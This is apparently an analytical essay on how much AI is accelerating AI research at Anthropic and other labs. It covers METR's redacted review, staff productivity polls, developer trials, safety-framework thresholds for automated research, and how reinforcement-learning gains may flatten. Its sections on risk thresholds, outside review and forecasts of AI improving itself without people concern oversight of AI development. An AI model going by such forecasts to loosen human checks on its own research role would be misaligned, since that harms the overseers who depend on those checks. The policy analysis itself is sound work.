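To see what METR's figures would mean for progress speedup, suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 15 points a year and now gain 30. If AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, it adds 12 points a year, and the models would gain 18 without it. Adding those 12 points to the old pace of 15 gives 27, a speedup of 27/15, or 1.8. The same calculation gives about 1.2 if the total acceleration is 1.3, and 2.6 if it is 3. These figures slightly understate AI's total effect because researchers already had some help from AI before October 2025.

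Now suppose, as Redwood Research estimates, that a third of the original progress came from larger training runs. That third is 5 points a year, and AI does not affect it. The other 10 points came from research on better algorithms, and AI raises them to 22. AI would then make research on algorithms 2.2 times as fast.

### What Anthropic removed from the report

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and say which depended on redacted material. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing evidence includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

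A reader would need these data to check the 80% figure. The index can show that progress sped up, but finding out why requires evidence from inside the research process.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also wrote that he shares many of METR's conclusions, and that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

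thezvi infers that METR has a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. That may be so, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. The redacted evidence might therefore leave a reader about as uncertain as METR is. METR also admits that criticising redactions could cost it access to companies in future, which gives it a reason to be mild. Its change of mind counts in its favour, since the team did not set out expecting to find a large speedup. Nor did Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who according to thezvi had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

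Anthropic's earlier public risk report, from August, called the speedup from AI significant but put it below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the company might plausibly have exceeded 2 overall. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

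A speedup of 1.97 is below 2, but it means research was already going almost twice as fast. A reader who wants to know only whether Anthropic has reached 2 could easily miss that.

### Why staff report a twelvefold gain

Anthropic's employees give a much higher number. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express notes that this is double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. In March, the median answer from research staff was about four times.

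METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. According to Infobae, its reasons include that people put little effort into their answers and that a gain for one person is not an equal gain for the company. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February risk report, for its small sample, framing and coarse questions.

Even if the answer of 12 were accurate, it would be a labour speedup, not a progress speedup. The table uses Redwood Research's formula to convert between the two for three possible labour exponents. The middle column shows the labour speedup implied by the estimate that AI makes progress 1.8 times as fast.

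| Labour exponent | Labour speedup needed for progress 1.8 times as fast | Progress speedup if staff really are 12 times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 13.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.55 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 3.1 | 4.1 |

If the exponent is 0.3, the staff could be right about their own work and METR about the company's progress. If it is 0.55, a twelvefold labour speedup would put the progress speedup near the top of METR's range, so the staff are more likely to be exaggerating. Nobody has measured the exponent well, so METR's result cannot show whether the labour speedup is nearer 4 or 12.

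The result counts against Anthropic's earlier view that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly a 40-fold productivity gain. Even the productivity gains the staff reported are well below that. Either labour matters more than Anthropic thought, or other causes account for much more of the acceleration than METR believes.

People may also be answering a different question from the one forecasters care about. Someone who asks AI for ten charts, when one would have been enough, may measure the speedup against the time it would have taken to draw all ten by hand. They would then truthfully report a large speedup, though the extra nine charts hardly advance the research. Redwood Research would prefer to survey employees who understand the different meanings of a productivity gain and have thought about AI forecasting, even if they are not a representative sample. It also suggests collecting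 detailed descriptions of people's work and using them to estimate the speedup, accounting for tasks they would have skipped without AI.

### METR's trials with software developers

METR distrusts such answers partly because of its own trial with experienced open-source developers, which ran from February to June 2025. Kwa used the same trial to estimate how much longer AI-assisted code is. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* describes how 16 developers listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, in large projects they had contributed to for years. METR then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

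The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) reports that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. Afterwards, the developers still believed it had made them 20% faster.

The random assignment makes this good evidence that people can be wrong even about the direction of the effect. It is weak evidence about AI in late 2026, because the models were far weaker and the developers knew their projects unusually well. The error was too small to explain the gap between 12 and 2 by itself. If the developers meant that AI had cut their time by 20%, they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting the Anthropic polls by the same factor would still leave a productivity gain of 8. Most of the remaining gap would have to come from the difference between one person's output and a company's progress, or from poll respondents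 making larger errors than the developers did.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why its results are unreliable. The main problem was that many more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who was willing to join. Some participants ran several agents at once, so their recorded times were a poor measure of how long each task took.

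The refusals probably make AI look less useful than it is. Suppose three developers each need 60 minutes for a task without AI, and 20, 40 and 60 minutes with it. AI makes the group 1.5 times as fast. If the developer who gains most refuses to take part, the measured speedup falls to 1.2 times. Becker and colleagues therefore think the experiment underestimates the speedup, although they cannot say by how much.

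The same problem will affect any future trial that requires people to work without AI. As AI becomes more useful, the people who benefit most become the hardest to recruit for the comparison group. A company could partly avoid this by assigning its own staff at random, but it would have to accept slower work from the group without AI.

### Code written and tasks completed

Claude now writes more than 90% of Anthropic's merged code, but the speedup depends partly on how long people spend checking it. Suppose an engineer used to spend half the week coding, and the rest of the job takes as long as before. If Claude writes 90% of the code and nobody needs to check it, the engineer can finish each project 1.8 times as fast. If checking Claude's code takes a third as long as writing it would have taken, the speedup falls to 1.4 times. If checking takes as long as writing, there is no speedup.

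Claude's share of code also cannot exceed 100%, unlike a speedup, which has no such limit, so from now on it can hardly reflect any further acceleration. The share has risen only a little since May, while staff's estimates of their own productivity have doubled within a few months. The share of research that Claude leads has more room to rise, but it measures delegation rather than speed.

The technology writer Ramez Naam reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), where he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. In November, OpenAI reported that agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours had doubled since March. That makes his reading harder to maintain, even if changes in what researchers delegate explain part of the rise.

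Naam's doubt still applies to speed, since a higher success rate does not show that OpenAI's models are improving faster. Agents might complete twice as many tasks while the company waits just as long for its experiments. To find out, someone would need to compare how quickly OpenAI's models improved before and after the agents got better, as METR did at Anthropic, and account for changes in compute.

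### Acceleration before autonomy

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. Bot Mutiny reports that AI cannot yet make major advances in the core of model training on its own, although researchers saw early hints that this might soon change. If METR is right, a company can improve its models nearly twice as fast while people still lead most of its research.

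In May, METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the chance of substantial acceleration before full automation. The two-date race also leaves this out. Suppose a forecaster expects full automation in three years and progress at the old pace until then. If progress instead ran at 1.8 times the old pace, those three years would bring 5.4 years' worth of progress. The forecaster could be right about the date and still badly underestimate how capable AI would be by then.

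METR's figure of 1.8 is uncertain, but it draws on a company's records, while Kokotajlo and Lifland's multipliers of 5 for the superhuman coder and 25 for the superhuman AI researcher were largely guesses. Someone who prefers a single date can still argue that, if those multipliers are right, most of the acceleration lies ahead and much of it could come within a short period.

Forecasters also disagree about how far to extend the trend. thezvi thinks that a twofold speedup puts the world several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, and that on a naive extrapolation, AI will be able to improve itself without people in less than a year. METR found no sign that algorithms, compute or data would block further progress in the next 12 months, which gives the extrapolation some support. But METR has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it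 received more detailed information. The speedup METR measured also came mostly from people working with AI, so it is weak evidence about when AI could do research without people or how fast that research would go.

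## Judging whether a threshold has been crossed

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold speedup, so reaching that level has practical consequences for the company. The large AI companies publish safety frameworks that name dangerous developments and the precautions they intend to have ready for each. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all include the automation of AI research. The worry, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that if AI makes each new model arrive sooner, the company has less time to check it before it starts helping with the research too.

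A company writing such a threshold, like a forecaster who wants a single date, has to pick a point in a gradual change.

### What the three frameworks measure

Anthropic's threshold, "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", concerns a rate of progress and appears in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Cotra (2026) summarises the two conditions for meeting it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. First, Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Second, it must be plausible that automated research explains the change, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

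This test is stricter than it looks because the baseline is the best sustained period of past progress rather than the average. Suppose a company's models used to gain 15 points a year on average and 18 a year in their best sustained period. A pace of 30 points a year is twice the average but only 1.67 times the best period.

Anthropic has changed the wording of its threshold for AI research several times. According to its change log (Anthropic, 2026), the company split the threshold in two in March 2025, with one part covering the ability to fully automate entry-level research work and the other the ability to cause a dramatic acceleration. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and described the acceleration as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers could take that to mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity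 of researchers, so in April Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of progress in overall capabilities.

Basing the threshold on overall progress rather than productivity made a large difference. The fourfold productivity gain that research staff estimated in March would have put Anthropic well past a threshold based on productivity, but Cotra calculates that AI must speed up researchers' work roughly four to nine times to double overall progress.

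Epoch AI's public index shows a 90% acceleration that probably came from reasoning models. Without the condition about causes, a similar acceleration could have brought a company close to the threshold in 2025 with almost no automation.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time such an improvement took in 2024 and the company sustains this pace for several months. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has one level for acceleration and another for automation.

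| Threshold | Ability or rate of progress | What would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Rate | Progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate, plausibly because of AI |
| OpenAI, High | Effect on researchers' work | Help equal to a mid-career engineer for each researcher |
| OpenAI, Critical | Either | A superhuman research scientist, or progress five times as fast for several months |
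| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Rate | Use of AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Ability | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |

These levels are far apart. OpenAI's survey comparing its latest internal model with a mid-career engineer closely follows the definition of High, and the answers suggest OpenAI has passed that level. But a twofold speedup like Anthropic's would be well below the rate OpenAI calls Critical. Google DeepMind gives no number for acceleration, so two people could accept the same measurement and disagree about whether it was "substantial".

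### A test that looked only for full automation

Anthropic applies its thresholds in Risk Reports, which it publishes every few months. In the February 2026 report, it argued that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating that research. Its automated tests could no longer show this because the model scored near the maximum on most of them, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

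METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why the survey could not support the conclusion. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which covered every probability below 50%. If all 16 respondents had thought the chance was 45%, they would all have chosen "unlikely", and Anthropic could have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold.

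Five of the 16 employees surveyed at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the 16 thought the model qualified. One of the five had never answered the question directly, and METR objected in the original version of its review that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Following up only on the alarming answers can still bias a survey, because it gives people a chance to lower their estimates but not to raise them.

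METR's objection to the whole argument matters more for forecasting. Even a perfect survey would have ruled out only full automation, and AI could speed up research dramatically before then. METR's example is a company where AI does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results while people choose the direction. In the earlier four-task example, AI that did those jobs ten times as fast gave a labour speedup of 3.57. With Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55, this would make research about twice as fast, even with people still choosing all the directions.

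METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. So Anthropic probably reached the right conclusion in February, but with a method that could have missed a large acceleration.

### Anthropic's change of position

The August report, which covered February to July, did address acceleration, but put it below a factor of 2 and still rated the risk from automated research as low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) finds noticeably less conviction than in February, partly because the best task-based tests were no longer informative.

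METR then examined this claim with far more access to Anthropic's data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These judgments are compatible, because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger. A company should therefore expect to cross such a threshold while the risk is still low.

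Anthropic's own position changed within days. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks in a prospectus, called an S-1 in the United States. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026) dates the relevant versions to 2 and 10 November. In the earlier one, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 5 November, in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" on the speed of progress at Anthropic, where the company stood against its policy, and what it would do to strengthen safety and security.

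Five days later, in the second amendment to the prospectus, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It added that it had not based this on what it had observed from current models. The day before, in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had said that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

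Zinner points out that these statements do not conflict, because the prospectus covers the progress Anthropic expects, while the documentation assesses only Mythos 5.2. They also show that, for any threshold based on a rate of progress, there may be no particular model that crosses it. A company can test whether one model can do a researcher's job, but its pace depends on every model it uses, as well as on its staff and chips.

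One could therefore defend several answers to when Anthropic met its threshold. METR finds it plausible that the company did so with its July models. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concluded from METR's findings on 6 November that the company had already crossed it. Anthropic made its formal determination on 10 November. Someone who counts only what Anthropic has observed from current models could say that it still has not met the threshold. Much of this disagreement would remain even if everyone had the same data, because the policy allows a company to count either what it observes or what it expects.

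### Why an estimate of 1.9 cannot settle it

METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration is below the threshold of 2, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic could not use this estimate to prove either that it had crossed the threshold or that it had not, so the result depends on who has the burden of proof.

As a rough guide, suppose the interval describes a probability distribution with its middle at 1.9, proportionally similar errors above and below, and a longer tail at the top. The true figure then has about a 40% chance of exceeding 2. That is too high to dismiss, but a company that acts only when the threshold is more likely than not to have been crossed would do nothing.

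More data would narrow the interval only slowly. If the estimate stayed at 1.9, ruling out 2 would require cutting the interval's margin above the estimate from 0.9 to 0.1. Statistical error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of independent observations, so this ninefold reduction would take about 80 times as many observations. Anthropic trains only a handful of new frontier models a year, and its pace would have changed long before it had trained enough of them.

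A policy can still give a clear answer if it states how to treat the uncertainty. The table shows three possible rules. Its last column assumes that the interval's bounds rise in proportion to the estimate.

| The company acts when | With an estimate of 1.9 and an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | Estimate at which the rule first applies |
|---|---|---|
| The top of the interval reaches 2 | It acts | 1.36 |
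| The estimate reaches 2 | It does not act | 2.00 |
| The bottom of the interval reaches 2 | It does not act | 2.53 |

If the acceleration factor doubled every year, the most cautious rule would apply almost eleven months before the least cautious one. This gap comes entirely from a statistical choice, and it is a long time when models are improving at twice their former pace.

Even this calculation understates the uncertainty, because the interval covers only one index and METR's staff considered a wider range plausible. Anthropic's public statements also each gave only one bound. In August it said the speedup was less than 2, while thezvi notes that its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, put the speedup at 1.5 or more. If both statements are right, they show only that the speedup was between 1.5 and 2.

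### Ability, effect and the time needed to confirm them

One clear advantage of an ability threshold is that a company can test a model before giving it research to do. But the February report shows that existing tests become too easy, and that a model may speed up the whole company by helping every researcher, even if it cannot replace any of them.

A threshold based on effect covers acceleration from any source, including people and AI working together, but evidence of an effect appears only after the acceleration has begun. At twice the usual pace, a company that waits six months to be sure will have made a year's worth of progress. OpenAI's requirement of a fivefold pace over several months allows even more progress, because three months at that pace would bring 15 months' worth of 2024 progress before the company could declare the level reached. OpenAI partly avoids this delay by also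 counting the ability of a superhuman research scientist, so it need not wait for the effect if it can recognise the ability.

Anthropic deals with the delay by counting what it expects from future models. This gives an earlier warning, but outsiders can check the expectation only if they see the forecasts and data behind it. It could also cause false alarms if those models fall short.

Requiring a sustained pace prevents a one-off jump from being counted as a change of pace. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose argument Rodriguez describes, attributes one such jump, at Claude Mythos, to its much larger training run. Allowing for the jump, he reads the benchmark scores as an acceleration of about 1.4. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR relied mainly on the redacted evidence. That is a reasonable defence of METR's judgment, but it doesn't let outsiders test Ord's reading.

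Sustaining a faster pace is also harder than reaching it. Cotra argues that researchers who move twice as fast use up the easier discoveries twice as fast, while the human workforce keeps growing at about its old rate. AI's help must keep increasing just to hold the new pace. Cotra thinks this could already have raised the labour speedup needed at Anthropic to around tenfold, though she calls the figure very uncertain. A sustained doubling is therefore stronger evidence than a brief one that AI's contribution is growing, provided computing power has not also started growing faster.

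A company could use different rules for different responses. It might tighten security and monitoring as soon as the top of the interval reached 2, since these precautions are useful even after a false alarm. It could wait until an acceleration had lasted several months before taking more expensive steps, such as delaying a training run.

### Who decides

Anthropic has reasons both to understate and to overstate its own pace. Crossing the threshold calls for costly precautions, but investors may like to hear that its models are improving quickly. The company also chooses which evidence to publish. However, thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* credits it with voluntarily disclosing a good deal of alarming information in August, which is some evidence of good faith.

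The terms of an outside review limit how much it can help. When METR reviewed the February report, Anthropic could veto publication, but it did not do so or redact anything. For the November review, Anthropic had the right to redact. Since April, Anthropic's policy has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews, and has required the trust to approve the reviewers. These are improvements, but readers still cannot repeat METR's analysis.

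It would help if a reviewer could apply the rule as well as comment on how the company applied it. The company would supply the data, and the reviewer would publish a yes or no on whether the threshold had been crossed, using criteria both had agreed on in advance. A yes or no would reveal far less about the research than METR's full analysis would. The reviewer would still depend on the company for accurate records.

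### The case for a bright line

A company's research doesn't change abruptly when its speedup passes from 1.9 to 2, so a critic of fixed thresholds can fairly say that the company should respond to all the evidence and become more careful as the speedup grows. Anthropic has moved in that direction. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* explains that the company's old policy would have required it to stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this requirement with more flexible responses, partly because competitors might not stop.

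*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the change, adds that the earlier commitments were never as firm as they seemed, since Anthropic could always revise its policy. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay, asks how much the company benefited from people who had relied on those promises. If governments or employees acted differently because they believed the commitments were firm, then removing them did harm even though the policy permitted it.

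A fixed number is also useful when change is gradual. A company whose speedup rises from 1.7 to 1.8 and then to 1.9 may never see a day when acting seems much more urgent than it did the day before. If it has chosen 2 in advance, it has to explain itself when it reaches 2, or explain why it changed the threshold. Because Anthropic had named a number, METR could compare 1.97 with it and object to the phrase "less than a factor of 2". METR could not have objected so precisely if Anthropic had only promised to act when progress became "substantially" faster.

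The arbitrariness does less harm if the line is well below the level the company considers dangerous, because an error of 0.1 then changes little besides the date of some precautions. The same error matters much more if the company has put off all its preparations until it is sure.

A clear threshold also needs a planned response. Rodriguez says that Anthropic had planned to have security strong enough to stop the world's best-resourced hackers, and to monitor everything in its AI development, by the time it reached its threshold. When the company announced that it had met the threshold, it said only that it was evaluating the implications. According to Playtech, Anthropic's founders acknowledged in a letter to investors that developing AI safely may require slowing the growth of its capabilities, but the letter doesn't specify a speedup at which Anthropic would do so.

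## Estimating how gains from reinforcement learning slow down

Predicting when gains from reinforcement learning will flatten is difficult in much the same way as setting a threshold for acceleration. Three things can slow the gains, and they may start at different times. Companies may be unable to keep increasing the computing power for reinforcement learning as quickly as they did at first. Each tenfold increase in computing power may improve models less than the one before. Companies may also run short of suitable tasks to train on.

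### The limit set by total compute

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that if reinforcement learning compute kept growing at the pace OpenAI set between o1 and o3, it would match the compute of the largest training runs perhaps within a year. Its growth would then slow to that of total training compute, roughly fourfold a year.

Suppose reinforcement learning uses 1% of the computing power in a training run and grows tenfold every five months, while the rest of the run stays the same size. After ten months, it has grown 100-fold and uses as much computing power as the rest of the run. If the rest grows fourfold a year, catching up takes about 13 months.

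The next tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute is much harder, because it would make the whole run 5.5 times as large. If total compute grows fourfold a year and all the extra goes to reinforcement learning, this increase takes about 15 months, compared with five for the previous one. The tenfold increase after that takes about 19 months.

Compute for reinforcement learning therefore grows about 250-fold a year before parity, after which its growth slows towards fourfold a year. Capability gains slow less sharply. In OpenAI's published charts, scores rise by roughly equal amounts each time this compute grows tenfold. The number of tenfold increases per year falls from 2.4 to 0.6, so if each still brought the same gain, extra compute would improve models a quarter as fast as before.

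This limit comes closest to giving a date for the slowdown, and the date doesn't depend much on the starting estimate of reinforcement learning compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a close relative of DeepSeek-R1, at 3.75% of pretraining compute. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1 itself is 20%. If reinforcement learning compute grows tenfold every five months, the difference between these figures changes the date when it matches pretraining compute by less than four months.

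Some companies probably already use as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, since 80,000 Hours puts reinforcement learning at more than half of training compute. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart suggesting that the two had used equal amounts of compute for that model.

The limit did not prevent the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic, although other research may have made up for slower growth in compute. Epoch AI had suggested that better data and algorithms might have caused most of the progress in reasoning models, in which case the models could keep improving quickly after compute growth slowed.

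### Curves with a ceiling

Equal gains from each tenfold increase cannot continue forever on a test with a maximum score of 100%. Khatri and colleagues therefore describe the results of a training run with an S-shaped curve:

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)^*B*)

Here *R*(*C*) is the share of attempts that succeed after the company has used an amount of compute *C* on reinforcement learning, and *R*₀ is the share at the start. *A* is the ceiling, the success rate the model approaches with unlimited compute. *C*ₘ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and *B* determines how steeply the curve rises. *B* and *C*ₘ describe efficiency, since they affect how much compute the model needs to get near its ceiling but not the ceiling itself.

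The table applies the formula to a hypothetical model that starts with a success rate of 20%.

| Compute spent | Ceiling 60%, *B* = 1 | Ceiling 60%, *B* = 2 | Ceiling 70%, *B* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of *C*ₘ | 23.6% | 20.4% | 24.5% |
| *C*ₘ | 40.0% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| 10 times *C*ₘ | 56.4% | 59.6% | 65.5% |
| 100 times *C*ₘ | 59.6% | 60.0% | 69.5% |

In the first case, two consecutive tenfold increases add 16.4 points each, but the next adds only 3.2. A forecaster who saw only the first two could easily conclude that the gains were steady.

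Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours for their experiments (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). In most of them, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, holding back 1,000 to measure progress. Their largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half of that run closely predicted the second. They also found that the method worked on a larger model and on a mixture of mathematics and code.

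These results are good evidence that a stable training run is predictable over a moderate increase in compute. But the predictions extended to only two or three times the compute used to fit the curves, well short of a tenfold increase. The largest run also took only 100,000 GPU-hours, which is small by the standards of frontier companies. The 200,000 chips on which xAI trained Grok 4 could complete that many in half an hour.

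The ceiling applies only to a particular model, dataset and training method. In one comparison, Khatri and colleagues raised it from 52% to 61% by using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer. Allowing longer answers slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. The larger model had a much higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter one, and overtook it with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Gains from one run can therefore flatten completely while a company's models keep improving, because the next run starts with a better model or method.

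Even within one run, a forecaster could date the flattening differently depending on which test scores they used. When Khatri and colleagues updated the model on small batches of problems, its scores on outside benchmarks stagnated early while its scores on the held-back problems were still rising.

### Ord's estimate of the cost

Toby Ord's *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* (November 2025) compares two ways a company can use more compute. It can train the model with more reinforcement learning, or it can let the finished model write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, which uses more compute for inference (running the model).

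Ord used two charts from OpenAI's launch of o1, both showing results on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore added roughly half as many points for each tenfold increase in compute, so using it to go from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much compute. A later OpenAI chart fits this estimate, with scores rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

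Ord then estimated how much more reinforcement learning compute it would take to match the jump from one GPT generation to the next, for which OpenAI had used about 100 times as much pretraining compute. Earlier studies suggest that matching such a jump through inference would take roughly 1,000 times as much compute. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, Ord estimates that it would take 1,000,000 times as much.

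The returns are poor partly because the model learns little from each attempt. In reinforcement learning, it may write thousands of words and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right, whereas in pretraining it can learn from every word it predicts. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining.

The early gains were still cheap because companies had started with so little compute for reinforcement learning. Ord estimates that they had already increased that compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million. He expected one or two more jumps in reasoning from a further 10-fold or 100-fold increase, and then no more cheap gains from this source.

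The figure of 1,000,000 is much less certain than the comparison on AIME. It relies on separate estimates of how inference compares with pretraining, one of which comes from experiments with board games. A small error in an estimated slope also causes a very large error in the estimate of required compute.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of its original charts, and the slopes come from only a few points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. Epoch AI notes that in Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the best method gained more than twice as many points per tenfold increase in compute as a widely used older one. If the same were true of OpenAI's models, Ord's 10,000-fold increase would shrink to less than 100-fold. Epoch AI warns that those experiments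 were much smaller than OpenAI's training runs, so the comparison shows only how sensitive the estimate is to the slope.

Epoch AI agrees with Ord that for tasks a model can already solve with enough reasoning, extra inference often looks like the better use of compute. But reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks that they couldn't do before with any amount of inference, and comparing AIME scores doesn't measure this.

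Ord and Epoch AI disagree more about what happens next. Ord expects most future gains to require longer chains of reasoning, which a company has to pay for every time someone uses the model. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. For example, an OpenAI model from April 2025 used about 43 million output tokens to solve about 27% of the problems on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, while one from December used only 5 million. After accounting for the newer model's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months. This weakens the case that the added cost will last, although a company that always wants the most capable model will keep paying the high initial price.

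### Training runs in 2026

Several developers have since reported that the gains are continuing. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows the success rate on training tasks rising log-linearly, meaning by the same amount each time the number of training steps doubles. Accuracy also rose smoothly on tasks the model had not seen in training. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports log-linear gains over thousands of steps in mathematics, science and coding. In *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026), the industry analysts Kourabi and Patel attributed major gains to increases in compute for reinforcement learning.

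This is evidence against a general halt, but developers choose which curves to publish. Log-linear growth also slows when a company adds the same amount of compute each month. If going from 1,000 to 2,000 steps adds five points, the next five points take another 2,000 steps and the five after that take 4,000. Meta measures training in steps without saying how much compute each step used, so nobody can use its chart to check Ord's estimate.

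An independent test of the two curve shapes came in October. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model in two separate runs, one on 48,000 mathematics problems and the other on the same problems plus 5,000 coding tasks. They fitted an S-shaped curve and a log-linear curve to the first 200 steps of each run. Both fitted very well and were often almost impossible to tell apart.

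Training then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the log-linear prediction. The run that included coding began to level off, even on some mathematics tests, and the log-linear curve increasingly overestimated its scores. A fairly small change in the training tasks therefore affected whether the gains appeared to flatten. Predictions were also less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics. The models were small, and with only one run of each kind, some of the difference between the runs could be due to chance.

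Cheng and colleagues also found that after training on mathematics, the model used fewer distinct strategies per question, 2.66 on average instead of 3.24. On several mathematics tests, it solved more problems than the original model when both had one attempt at each, but fewer when both had 1,024. Much of the gain seems to have come from using familiar strategies more reliably, which would limit how much training can improve a model. However, on a type of puzzle that the original model rarely solved, the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. Reinforcement learning can therefore also extend what a model can do in practice, at least where it starts out weak.

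Gains from reinforcement learning also depend on the quality of the original model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) studies models that first learn chess from records of human play and then improve through reinforcement learning. A model's performance after reinforcement learning could be forecast from how well it predicted moves after pretraining, so diminishing returns in the first stage carried over to the second. If this also holds for large language models, better pretraining could raise performance that seemed to have leveled off, and weaker progress in pretraining could make it level off sooner.

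Saturated tests can also make gains appear to flatten. Microsoft AI's model already gets 97.0% on the 2025 AIME, so a forecaster estimating when gains in mathematics flatten would have to keep switching to harder tests.

There is much less evidence about tasks that are hard to grade. The curves from Microsoft AI, Khatri and colleagues, and Cheng and colleagues all come from tasks whose answers a computer can check. None measures whether reinforcement learning makes a model better at choosing research questions. Gains in that skill could already be flattening or have barely begun.

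### The supply of training tasks

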